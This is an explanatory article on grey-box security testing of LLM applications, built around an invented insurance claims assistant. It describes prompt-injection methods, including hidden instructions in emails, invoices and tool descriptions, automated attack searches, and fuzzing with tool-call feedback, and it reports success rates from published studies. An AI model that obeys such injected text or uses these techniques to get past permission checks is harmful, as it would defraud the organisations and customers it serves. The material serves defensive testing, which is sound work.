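# Grey-box penetration testing of LLM applications: combining compliance analysis with adversary simulation

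## Penetration tests, compliance reviews and the parts of an LLM application

Grey-box penetration testing of LLM applications is authorised security testing in which testers attack a product using partial knowledge of how it works inside. An LLM application is a deployed product built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. Examples include customer-service bots, coding assistants and tools that summarise a mailbox. Besides the model, such a product includes the developers' prompts, connections to data and tools, accounts and ordinary software.

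Security teams can check a product against written requirements, and they can attack it. Different people often do these two jobs, but a grey-box assessment can combine them because the design documents used to check the requirements also show an attacker what to target.

As an invented example, suppose an insurer has built a "claims assistant" for small claims. It reads customers' emails and attachments, searches a policy handbook, looks up claims and drafts replies. It can also propose payments of up to 500 euros, which a clerk approves. An outside provider owns and hosts the model, so the insurer sends it text and gets text back. The sums are small, but strangers write much of what the model reads, and the same model can look up claims and start a payment.

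### Three ways to examine it

In a penetration test, testers attack a system with its owner's permission and try to demonstrate weaknesses in it. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes this as a way to gain assurance by trying to breach a system's security with an adversary's tools and techniques. Definitions vary, and *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven. In one, the assessors use all available documentation. In another, they mimic real-world attacks, which usually start with much less documentation. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Penetrationstests* (2026), a guide from a German IT security association, deals with this variation by having the client and testers agree beforehand on the target, what the testers know, their permissions and starting point,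 and how long they have. It doesn't count a purely automated scan for known flaws as a penetration test, because no expert has removed the false alarms or judged what harm a real flaw could do in that setting. A test's results describe the application only at the time of testing, since both applications and attackers' methods change.

A compliance review determines whether the system meets the requirements written in a law, a contract or the company's own policy. The reviewer takes the requirements one by one and looks for the control behind each. A control is a measure meant to prevent, limit, detect or repair a harm, such as the clerk's approval. Reviews vary in depth. TeleTrusT describes an audit as work with documents and interviews, with an occasional look at configuration data and logs but no deeper technical tests. NIST's definition of *security control assessment* is more demanding,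 because assessors determine how far the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A manual can state that the application logs every tool call, and the manager in the interview can sincerely believe it, even though a full disk stopped the logging months ago. In a grey-box assessment, compliance analysis therefore covers whether the control works as well as what the document says.

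An adversary simulation tests whether a particular attacker would succeed and whether anyone would notice. Testers choose a realistic attacker's goal and pursue it with the means that attacker would have. NIST defines a *red team exercise*, in which a group of people play the attackers, as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions, so the testers examine staff as well as systems. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a scheme for threat-led tests of financial firms, contrasts red team tests with penetration tests, which assess technical and configuration weaknesses, often in a single isolated system. A red team test also covers people, processes, detection and response. Under the scheme, only a small control group knows about the test in advance, and there is no pass or fail result. TeleTrusT's rule of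 thumb is that an organisation with no defending team needs no red teaming. It also says that penetration testers try to find as many weaknesses as they can within the agreed scope, while a red team needs only one route to its goal and can leave many other flaws unfound.

These activities can lead to different findings about the claims assistant. Suppose a reviewer confirms that a clerk approves every payment, so the insurer meets its requirement. A penetration tester then finds that text in an attachment can change the amount the model proposes, which is a weakness whether or not any requirement mentions it. A fraudster with only an email account could collect money this way if the clerk missed the odd amount, as might happen after reviewing dozens of proposals that day. To find out whether the clerk would catch it, testers have to submit a manipulated proposal to a clerk who is not expecting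 it.

### One email on its way through the application

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang et al., 2025) divides an LLM application into three layers. The system shell is the ordinary outer software, such as interfaces and the modules that run tools. Prompt orchestration composes the text sent to the model. The inference core is the model itself, with its settings and safety mechanisms. Behaviour becomes less predictable with each layer from the shell to the core, so it matters a good deal which layer enforces a limit.

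Before the email arrives, the insurer's developers have written a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. It might describe the assistant's job and tone and set a payment limit of 500 euros. The insurer controls the whole prompt, but a limit that exists only there works only when the model follows it.

The next part is the user's input. In a chatbot, the user types it into a box. In the insurer's application, it arrives through a connector, a link through which the application reads outside data or acts on another system. The customer controls both the message and the invoice. The insurer's software can restrict the size and type of an attachment, but it has much less control over what the attachment means.

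The application also fetches material that may help with the answer, a step called retrieval. In this case, it fetches passages from the policy handbook and the claim record. The insurer wrote the handbook, so its content is fairly safe as long as outsiders cannot edit it. The claim record is less safe because it may also include what the customer stated earlier. Search code selects the passages, and access rules in the database, if the developers have set any, determine whose claims the search can reach.

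Some applications have memory, which means the software saves notes or past conversation and adds them to later requests. The developers decide what it saves and for how long, but other people may have written the text, so a hostile sentence can reappear weeks after the conversation that introduced it.

All of this goes to the provider as one long text, and the model returns text. The provider controls the model and its safety training. The insurer chooses the model and its settings, and neither company can predict exactly what the model will write about a given phone.

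The model's output may include a tool call, which is a structured request with the values filled in, for example to look up a claim or propose a payment. The model writes the call after processing all the input above, including the customer's invoice, but software in the shell carries it out. The permission check belongs in that software, where code compares the request with fixed rules before anything happens. If that code rejects every amount over 500 euros, no wording in an email will change the outcome, because the code never processes the email. If the limit appears only in the system prompt, the same model that processes the invoice must also enforce the limit against any instructions the invoice contains. After the permission check, a clerk reviews the proposal as a human safeguard. Because the model wrote the proposal, much of the value of this review depends on whether the screen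 also shows the original invoice.

The draft reply goes through an output filter, which checks it for information that should not leave the company, such as another customer's details. The insurer sets the filter's rules. Some filters are simple code and some are themselves language models, with a language model's weaknesses.

The software also writes a log. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, recommends that developers record enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool use. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. The insurer decides what goes into its own log, though some of the text in it will come from the attacker. The insurer's contract with the provider determines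 whether the provider keeps another log and whether the insurer may see it.

Examining each part alone would miss some faults. Ma and colleagues point out that many arise in the handover between layers. For example, a formatting error in the shell can produce a wrong prompt, and the first visible symptom is a strange answer from the model two steps later.

### Why instructions and data share a channel

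A model can follow instructions in an invoice because it receives the invoice and the insurer's own instructions as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it handles text. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers usually write a fixed prompt with a gap in it, and the software inserts the user's text into the gap before sending the result to the model. The model then computes which token is likely to come next. David C summarises this by saying that there are no data and no instructions inside a model, only the next token.

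SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, but it has a proper fix. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the values so that the database engine can never interpret a value as a command. David C argues that LLMs have no counterpart to this and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. On this view, a better comparison is the confused deputy, a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable".

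Developers try to mark the difference by putting outside content between delimiters and labelling where each passage came from. They also use what *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls trust layers, with system instructions at the top, the user's instructions one level below and instructions in tool data at the bottom. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary. *Systems Security Foundations* explains why this weakness is serious when there is an attacker. A separation that holds only with some probability leaves exceptions. Ordinary users would come across these occasionally, but an attacker can look for them with an optimiser, a program that searches for inputs that get through.

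*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is mathematically impossible in models that turn instructions and data alike into vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space, with no enforced separation between the two. The result does not rule out reducing attacks to a low success rate, or building an architecture that does enforce a separation.

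Even that architecture would not fully protect the insurer from hostile data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that such data can still do harm through the arguments of a tool call when the model follows no outside instruction. For example, a forged invoice with an inflated amount, a kind of fraud insurers faced long before they used language models, contains no command. The model correctly copies the inflated amount into a payment proposal.

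### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application and indirect when the model reads it in outside content. A direct injection requires access to the application, such as an account or a public chat window, while an indirect one requires only a place to leave text that the model will read. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, which the recruiter's system then treats as an order to approve the candidate. An instruction in an email to the claims assistant is also indirect, even if the customer making the claim planted it, because the model receives the email as material to process.

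The distinction dates from the first wave of these products. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, and on purpose-built test applications. When a user let Bing Chat read the current web page, hidden text on that page could steer the model. Greshake and colleagues also listed emails and shared code as delivery routes, and described how an injection could copy itself into an application's memory and persist into later sessions.

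Liu and colleagues studied direct injection in the same year, without access to the prompts or structure of their targets. In a pilot on ten commercial applications, the attacks known at the time partially succeeded on only two. Some products treated the input as material to analyse rather than a question to answer. Others required particular formats, or ran through several steps and timed out before showing any result. The researchers then built HouYi, a tool that infers what an application does from its answers and adapts the attack to it. With HouYi they found 31 of 36 applications susceptible, and ten vendors confirmed the findings. The improvement may not be due only to what HouYi inferred about each target, because the design of the attacks and the set of applications had also changed.

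For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the security company Gray Swan AI analysed a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models across 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The competition counted attempts on models, while Liu and colleagues counted applications, so the difference between 3.2% and their 31 of 36 doesn't measure three years of progress.

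It is harder to establish how often criminals try these attacks. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks to LLM applications, for the third year in a row. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, though the count would also be low if most attackers still had easier ways in. At least some attackers are trying injection. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant.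 Such a message could plausibly reach an inbox like the claims assistant's.

OWASP advises developers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach. David C relays a short version of this idea from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The claims assistant breaks this rule because it can look up claims and propose payments even while reading mail from anyone. The permission check and the clerk must then catch whatever the model gets wrong.

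## What a grey-box tester knows

What the insurer tells a tester beforehand partly determines how quickly they find a gap in the claims assistant's permission check. A tester given only an email address has to guess that the model can propose payments, while one given the list of tools knows this and the 500-euro limit from the start. A test that starts from such a list is grey-box. NIST's glossary defines *gray box testing* as testing that assumes "some knowledge of the internal structure and implementation detail" of the system.

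A grey-box tester has "some knowledge" of the system, which could mean anything from a one-page diagram to everything except the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. People also call a test grey-box when the testers get only a customer account, which gives them access to the system rather than knowledge of how it works.

### Knowledge, access, feedback and permission

A client can give a tester four separate things, and the word "grey-box" tends to blur them.

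A grey-box tester's knowledge of the application's internals includes the wording of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and a diagram of which component passes data to which.

Access is what testers can reach, such as accounts, interfaces and places where they can leave text. For the claims assistant, an ordinary email address counts as access, because anyone can write in.

Feedback is what testers can observe after each attempt. A customer sees only the reply, while a tester with a trace also sees a step-by-step record of the request's path through the application. In one attempt, the trace might show that the model proposed a payment of 900 euros and the permission check refused it. In another, it might show that the model ignored the attacker's text. The emailed reply would be the same both times, but the tester could use the trace to see which attempt is worth developing.

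Permission is what the client allows. A tester's account may be technically able to overwrite the policy handbook even though the agreement forbids it.

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists an attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data or the ability to query a model, separately from the attacker's knowledge. The two interact, because an attacker who cannot change the source code may still build a stronger attack after reading it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to a model, information about it and the time evaluators have. The record should include time too, because someone with four weeks can make more use of the same documents than someone with two days.

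A test is grey-box if the owner has given the testers part of the non-public information about how the application works internally. Accounts, traces and permissions do not affect this label, but the test report should list them alongside it, because two grey-box tests that start from identical documents can differ greatly in all three.

The table shows what testers may receive at each level.

| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
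|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Only what the application's replies reveal | The current system prompt and tool descriptions, or a summary of their rules | Every prompt and template, with earlier versions and the code that assembles them |
| Connectors | Only those an ordinary user can see | A list of connectors, what each can read or do, and under whose account | Their source code and full configuration, including the permission rules |
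| Architecture | Public documentation | A diagram of components and data flows, with the model's name and version | Complete design documents and source code, plus the model's weights if the owner has them |
| Data | The tester's own messages and files | A description of each data source and who can edit it, with invented sample records | The full contents of the retrieval store and memory, or an exact copy |
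| Logs | None | Traces and tool calls from the tester's own sessions | All logs, and the rules that trigger alerts |

The row on logs mixes knowledge with feedback. Testers can learn how the application has behaved from last month's logs and see what their own attempt just did in a live trace.

Not everyone defines grey-box access this way. According to the security company Vaadata's page *LLM Penetration Testing*, grey-box testers receive user accounts, functional documentation, a description of the model's capabilities and an inventory of tools, but only white-box testers see system prompts. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists system prompts under grey-box access. A client therefore cannot tell from the label "grey-box" on a test report whether the testers saw the system prompt.

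### Competing meanings of the term

In ordinary penetration testing, the term "grey-box" describes what the client discloses. Drummond Group's *PCI Pen Test Checklist* (2021), a compliance firm's guide to tests under the payment card industry's security standard, calls an assessment grey-box when the client provides partial details of the target systems and white-box when the details are complete.

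In fuzzing, "grey-box" has a different meaning. A fuzzer is a program that mutates a valid input and runs the target on the result, many thousands of times, in search of a failure. A black-box fuzzer does this without seeing inside the target, while a grey-box fuzzer also collects some lightweight information about each run, most often which branches of the code the input reached. It keeps the inputs that reached new branches as starting points for further mutation. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, explains that grey-box fuzzers use approximate information to gain speed, and that the borders between black-, grey- and white-box fuzzing are not always clear. The test counts as grey-box because the fuzzer uses feedback from each run, even if the person running it has never read a design document.

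*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this meaning to LLM agents, which are applications in which the model chooses its own sequence of tool calls. Code coverage is a poor guide for testing agents, because an agent may run the same code for actions with very different consequences, such as reading a file and overwriting one. VeriGrey instead records the sequence of tools called in each attempt and uses it as feedback. This requires an agent modified to record its tool calls and the ability to run the same task repeatedly, neither of which is available to an attacker who controls only a web page or an email.

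A third meaning concerns knowledge of the organisation around the model. In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026), an assessment begins with a black-box stage, in which testers scan the model for general weaknesses regardless of its use. The grey-box stage then adds knowledge of the client's rules, users, industry and deployment of the model, though the model itself can stay completely opaque. For the claims assistant, this would include knowing that clerks review dozens of proposals a day, which kinds of claim are most common and what the handbook promises for a cracked phone screen. Without the handbook, a tester could not tell a wrong answer from a merely odd one. Some of this would be as useful to a fraudster as the system prompt, and it is knowledge in the ordinary sense, so it fits the definition above. But a tester who knew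 only the business would not know how the permission check works.

The largest mismatch is with research on auditing AI models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) grades access to the model itself. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. White-box access includes the weights and the ability to train the model further (fine-tuning). The paper puts source code, documentation and the developer's own test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

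On Casper and colleagues' scale, someone who has read the insurer's prompt, tool list and diagram, but gets only text back from the provider's model, has black-box access with some outside-the-box information. A penetration tester would call that a grey-box test. Conversely, an auditor who could see token probabilities, but knew nothing about the insurer's product, would have grey-box access to the model but would start testing the application with almost no information. They conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access and methods the auditors had, and the different uses of "grey-box" are another reason to state these explicitly.

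Dehghantanha and Homayoun's use of "grey-box" comes closest to suiting an LLM application, although their subject is investigation after an incident. Their grey-box investigator has the prompts, logs, retrieval stores, tool-call traces and configuration, but not the model's weights or training data. The typical example is a company that deploys somebody else's model, as the insurer does. The insurer's own engineers have only grey-box knowledge of the complete claims assistant, so it could not offer a fully white-box test even if it handed over every file it owns.

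### Hard cases

Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the three levels as a rough shorthand because testers often have only partial access in practice, such as logs without prompts or weights without training data. These cases are a good way to test the definition.

Suppose the insurer hands over a system prompt that it replaced two months ago. The testers have an internal document, so the test will be grey-box on paper, but they know little about the prompt in use, and some of what they believe about it is false. It is safer to treat the prompt as unknown until they have compared the text with the application's behaviour. They should also report the mismatch, since it suggests that the insurer does not track which version is live. A version number and date on each document would prevent most such mismatches. The hosted model needs a version too, because a provider's unannounced updates can make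 earlier results impossible to reproduce, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note.

If someone has posted the prompt on a public forum, a tester who finds it there has no inside knowledge, because anyone can read it. The test is still black-box, however much the tester learns from the prompt. It becomes grey-box if the insurer confirms that the posted text is genuine and current, because an outsider could only guess at that.

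The most common case that is hard to label is probably a test with full source code but a closed, hosted model. In the three layers that Ma and colleagues describe, the testers have white-box knowledge of the system shell and the prompt orchestration, and black-box access to the inference core. Vaadata's white-box package, which includes system prompts, source code and configuration, is similar. "Grey-box" is more accurate for the application as a whole, because nobody on the client's side can look inside the model to find out why it followed one email and ignored another. The most informative record gives the level of access for each layer. Ma and colleagues also observe that testing becomes more complex and costly towards the core, so the source code gives testers access to the layers that were already easiest to test.

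Testers with logs but no account may know a great deal about past prompts, tool calls and errors, but they cannot attack anything without some way to send input, so their work is a document review. This situation hardly arises with the claims assistant, which accepts email from anyone, but it would with an internal tool that only staff can open.

Testers given an administrator account but no documents start with a lot of access and no knowledge of the system. They may learn the system prompt within minutes if the administration page displays it. The record should therefore state what the testers knew at the start and what they learned from the account. It should also list findings made through the account separately, because an attack that begins there shows what a dishonest or hacked administrator could do and is poor evidence of what a customer could do.

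### What the claims assistant's tester receives

For the worked example, the insurer gives its testers these documents:

- the current system prompt, with its version number and the date it went live;
- the description of each tool the model can call, with its parameters and the 500-euro limit;
- a diagram of the route from an incoming email to the clerk's screen, including the name and version of the hosted model;
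- a list of the data sources and saved memory, stating who can edit each one;
- the written requirements that the insurer believes the application meets.

The testers get email addresses for two invented customers, each with an open claim. They can then try to make the assistant reveal one customer's details to the other without exposing a real person's data. They also get a test interface that passes tool calls straight to the permission check. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends testing this layer independently of the model by sending it crafted calls. Otherwise a failed attack is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the malicious text or the check may have blocked the resulting tool call. As Casper and colleagues point out, black-box testers have the same problem with input and output filters, which they cannot study separately from the rest of the system.

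For feedback, the testers see traces of only their own emails. They are allowed to try to get payments on the two invented claims and to read one customer's claim through the other's mailbox. They must leave real customers' claims alone.

The insurer withholds its source code because reading it would take up much of a short test and turn the work on the outer layers into a white-box review. It also withholds passwords and access keys, since an application isn't expected to withstand an attacker who already has them. It leaves out real claims because the invented ones are enough for the test. It doesn't disclose the rules that trigger security alerts, either. Testers who knew that five failed tool calls in an hour raise an alarm would stop at four, and the insurer would not find out whether its monitoring catches someone who doesn't know the rule. The insurer can't provide the model's weights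 or training data because it has never had them.

### The argument for telling the testers

The case for disclosing this much has three premises:

1. A defence should still work when the attacker knows how the system is designed.
2. Given time, real attackers learn much of the design.
3. Testers have much less time than attackers.

The owner should tell testers what an attacker could eventually find out, so that the testers can spend their time on the attacks.

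The idea that a defence should survive disclosure comes from cryptography. Petitcolas (2023) recounts in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. In the modern version, a cipher's security must rest on its key alone, and its users should assume everything else is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas also gives a wider reading for any security system, in which every secret is a place where the system can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

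Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even when everything but the key is public, applies only in part to an LLM application. The model has no equivalent of the key, and an attacker who has read the system prompt may well write a more persuasive injection. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers broke every model at least some of the time. If the principle required a model to resist every attacker who knows its instructions, none of those models would satisfy it.

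It applies much better to the software around the model. The permission check should refuse a payment of 600 euros even if the attacker has read every line of its code. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* similarly says that developers should treat the system prompt as neither a secret nor a security control. So if an application passes a test only because the testers had not seen the prompt, the owner has learned little about the application's controls.

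Kerckhoffs did not require anyone to publish their design, and secrecy can still slow attackers down, though less so when they can easily learn the design for themselves. OWASP thinks attackers will almost certainly work out many of the prompt's restrictions by using the application and observing the results, even if they never see the exact wording. Liu and colleagues' tool HouYi automated part of this process in 2023.

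Such inference works best for the parts of the design that affect the visible replies. A fraudster could learn from a few emails that the assistant handles small claims differently from large ones. The alert rules don't show in the replies, so an outsider would have trouble learning them. Probing by email is also slow, and every attempt leaves a record with the insurer. The assumption that attackers learn the design is therefore strong for the prompt and the tools, weaker for the network behind them, and weakest for the monitoring. A former employee, however, might know all of it.

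The least controversial premise is that testers are short of time. Drummond Group warns that a black-box test may need more time, money and resources to meet the card industry's requirements. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of frontier AI models often get days instead of weeks. Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the insurer pays for ten days of testing and the testers use three to find out which tools exist, they have seven left to attack those tools. A fraud ring can spend months on the same discovery. Documents also improve the tests themselves. Casper and colleagues argue that documents help auditors design tests, notice likely problems and trace a failure to its source. They add that the results of internal evaluations let auditors concentrate on what the developer has not already tried.

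These premises support disclosing the prompt, the tool list and the diagram, but not everything. They give little reason to disclose the insurer's alert rules, for example. They also do not imply that an attack that took an informed tester two hours would take a stranger as long.

### Objections to disclosure

One objection to grey-box testing is that it is unrealistic, because real attackers do not receive a folder of documents. Black-box testing does have an advantage here. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every AI audit needs at least black-box access, because querying the actual system gives results that reflect how it would behave in practice.

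A grey-box test can keep most of this advantage if the attacks still go through the normal channel. Suppose a tester learns about the payment tool from the documents and then, using only an email attachment, gets the model to propose 400 euros for a claim worth 80. The model would presumably do the same for a stranger who sent that attachment. The documents do distort the estimate of how long a stranger would need to think of the attack and how many failed attempts would show up in the logs first. Testers can limit this distortion by recording which disclosed facts they used in each successful attack, so that the insurer can judge whether an outsider could have learned them. Results from the direct interface to the permission check need separate treatment, since no customer has such an interface.

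If the insurer mainly wants to know how long a stranger would take to get in, the objection is right and the insurer should commission a black-box test. Realism about the attacker's starting knowledge matters less when the goal is to find as many weaknesses as possible in ten days. Casper and colleagues argue similarly that white-box audits of models are more useful for finding problems, even if users will have only black-box access to the finished system.

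Another worry is that testers will anchor on the official diagram. A diagram shows what its author believed when drawing it. If a developer connected the assistant to a shared calendar last spring and told nobody, testers who work through the boxes one by one may never look for the calendar. This seems to me[...]

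## How much partial knowledge changes attack success

Testers are given documents on the assumption that informed testers succeed more often. Researchers have checked this by running similar attacks with different amounts of information about the target. The effect ranges from almost nothing to a more than threefold increase in success, depending on what the attacker learned and how good the attack already was.

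### AgentDojo, the usual test bed

Many of these experiments run in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an LLM agent carries out tasks while some of the text it reads comes from an attacker. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together they have 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. Each environment also has five to nine attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

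In the bill-paying task, the bill can contain the attacker's text. The agent opens the file and calls whatever tools it chooses. A short program then inspects the simulated bank to see whether the attacker got the money. A check like this, on records or system state, is called an oracle. Debenedetti and colleagues prefer it to using a language model as a judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

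AgentDojo gives every attacker a large advantage by placing the hostile text only where the agent will read it during the user's task. In a real application, the attacker has to find such a place, and the insurer's diagram and list of data sources would help. Experiments in AgentDojo can't measure how much they would help because even the "uninformed" attackers have their text placed for them.

### Knowing a name

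A name is the smallest piece of knowledge anyone has tested. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a GPT-4o agent with a text addressed to "the model" and presented as coming from "the user". It achieved the attacker's goal in 45.8% of cases. Using the correct names for both raised the rate to 47.7%, while a wrong user name cut it to 23.2% and a wrong model name to 23.7%.

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, repeated the comparison with attacks meant to make a banking agent leak personal data it has seen while working. The success rate was 12.69% without names, 15.8% with the user's correct name and 16.79% with both names correct. With a wrong name of either kind, it was 11.1%. The paper gives no sample size for these figures. Its main test paired 16 banking tasks with four injections, and if the comparison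 used the same 64 cases, about two more attacks succeeded with the user's correct name than without names.

Both studies found that correct names help a little. Wrong names halved the success rate in one study and barely changed it in the other. It is still worth checking what testers believe about an application, since a confident mistake can lower the success rate more than a correct belief raises it. But names are a poor substitute for design documents because they reveal nothing about how the application works.

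### Knowing the internal prompt

*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a much more informative document. It targeted coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Developers can add tools from outside suppliers, and the model receives a written description of each tool with every request. An attacker who supplies a tool can therefore hide an injection in its description and reach the model whatever the developer asks for. The goal was to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

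The researchers started with the leaked system prompts and tool definitions of five commercial agents. They used these to simulate each agent, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. They then tried each of ten commands on ten user requests, for 100 test cases per agent. An automated search wrote the tool descriptions. One language model proposed a version, another scored the agent's responses, and the first revised its text for up to 20 rounds. In the runs below, the search refined the descriptions on two user requests before the test.

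| Simulated agent | No internal prompt | Related public prompt | Exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

The related prompts were versions people had posted online, similar but not identical to those in the simulated agents. On average they helped as much as the exact text. Each command had its own search, so the 100 cases per agent contain only about ten separate attacks, and a lucky or unlucky search can shift the result by several points. The results therefore don't establish that an old prompt is better for attacking Copilot, but an outdated prompt may still be useful to testers.

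The gains also varied widely around the average. The exact prompt added 87 points on Cursor but only ten on Cline, where the attack already worked more than half the time.

I would not read the 20% as the best an outsider could do.

The search begins by analysing the prompt, and after a refusal it looks in the prompt for the rule that caused it. Without the prompt, both steps lose their main input. A hand-written attack from earlier work by several of the same researchers succeeded in 50% of cases on the same simulated agents. On Trae it succeeded in 78%, compared with 1% for the search without the prompt. The hand-written attack's results aren't a clean measure of an outsider's chances either, because the earlier work had also extracted the agents' prompts.

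With the exact prompt, average success also rose from 70% to 87% when the search used eight user requests for practice instead of two. The researchers then tried these stronger attacks on agents with the same prompts but other underlying models (GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and average success fell to 26%. Success fell from 85% to almost zero on Copilot but was still 95% on Cline with GPT-5. The attacker's knowledge of the prompt was equally accurate, but the search had fitted the attack wording to one model. Testers should therefore attack the model version that the application actually uses. Against the five real products, the attacks succeeded in 50% of cases.

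These percentages don't apply to the claims assistant because a customer can't add a tool to it, but a customer might obtain its prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) studies prompt extraction by an attacker who knows only that a chat interface uses a language model. It accepts an extracted prompt when repeated attempts and different methods produce similar text. This agreement doesn't prove that the text is genuine, but if a related prompt is nearly as useful as the exact one, an attacker may need only a rough copy.

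### Watching the tool calls

QueryIPI varied what the attacker had read. VeriGrey, the fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues that uses tool calls as feedback, shows what a tester can gain from observing each attempt. Its search works as follows:

1. The tester modifies the agent so that it records every tool call, with its arguments.
2. VeriGrey runs the user's task with a standard injection for each of the attacker's goals and stores the resulting sequences of tool calls.
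3. It picks a stored injection and decides how many variants to make. An injection earns one variant for reaching a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to another and one for a new complete sequence.
4. A language model writes the variants, using the earlier text, the tool calls that followed it and the user's task.
5. VeriGrey runs the agent on each variant. If the oracle confirms the attacker's goal, it saves the attack as a finding. If the goal failed but the sequence of tools is new, it keeps the variant for further work.
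6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has achieved every goal or run the agent 100 times.

For example, VeriGrey would keep an injection that makes an agent look up a payment recipient but not send money, because a small change to the injection may be enough to trigger the payment.

VeriGrey's second feature, separate from this feedback, ties the attacker's goal to the user's task so that the hostile action appears necessary to complete it.

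Zhang and colleagues ran one campaign for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with up to 100 runs of the agent per campaign. They measured the share of the attacker's goals that succeeded at least once. A campaign had 8.7 goals on average, so each goal got about 11 or 12 runs, and the percentages are much higher than a per-attempt success rate would be. Compared with a black-box fuzzer they wrote with neither feature, VeriGrey raised the share from 37.7% to 70.7% with GPT-4.1, from 36.8% to 47.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 67.6% to 81.7% with Qwen-3 235B. The same model ran the agent and wrote the attacks, so differences between the models reflect both how well each one resists attacks and how well it writes them.

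The gain of 33 points with GPT-4.1 combines both features. The researchers also switched off each one separately, which makes it possible to divide up the gain:

| Goals achieved with GPT-4.1 | No link to the user's task | Link to the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool-call feedback | 37.7% | 59.6% |
| Tool-call feedback | 44.0% | 70.7% |

Removing the link from the full system lowered attack success by 25.8 points according to the paper, although the printed percentages differ by 26.7. Feedback added 11.1 points with the link and 6.3 without it, so it accounts for between a fifth and a third of the total gain. This share is approximate because the 37.7% figure comes from a separate program that may differ in other ways.

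Whether the link also counts as a benefit of grey-box testing depends on how the attacker learns the user's task. VeriGrey's algorithm takes the task as an input, but its instructions to the attack-writing model describe it as a guess. A fraudster could guess the claims assistant's task without any documents, since anyone who emails a claim knows the assistant will process it. A black-box attacker could therefore use the link too, so the fairer comparison is between 59.6% and 70.7%. By that comparison, grey-box feedback itself added about 11 points with GPT-4.1. Nobody switched off the features separately for the other two models, where the two together added only 10.6 and 14.1 points.

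Feedback helped most with difficult goals, which usually need more steps. Success on AgentDojo's hard goals was 43.3% with feedback and 21.6% without it, while success on easy and medium goals rose by 9.0 and 9.9 points. In the claims assistant, traces would probably be most useful for an attack that has to find another customer's claim and then put its details into a reply.

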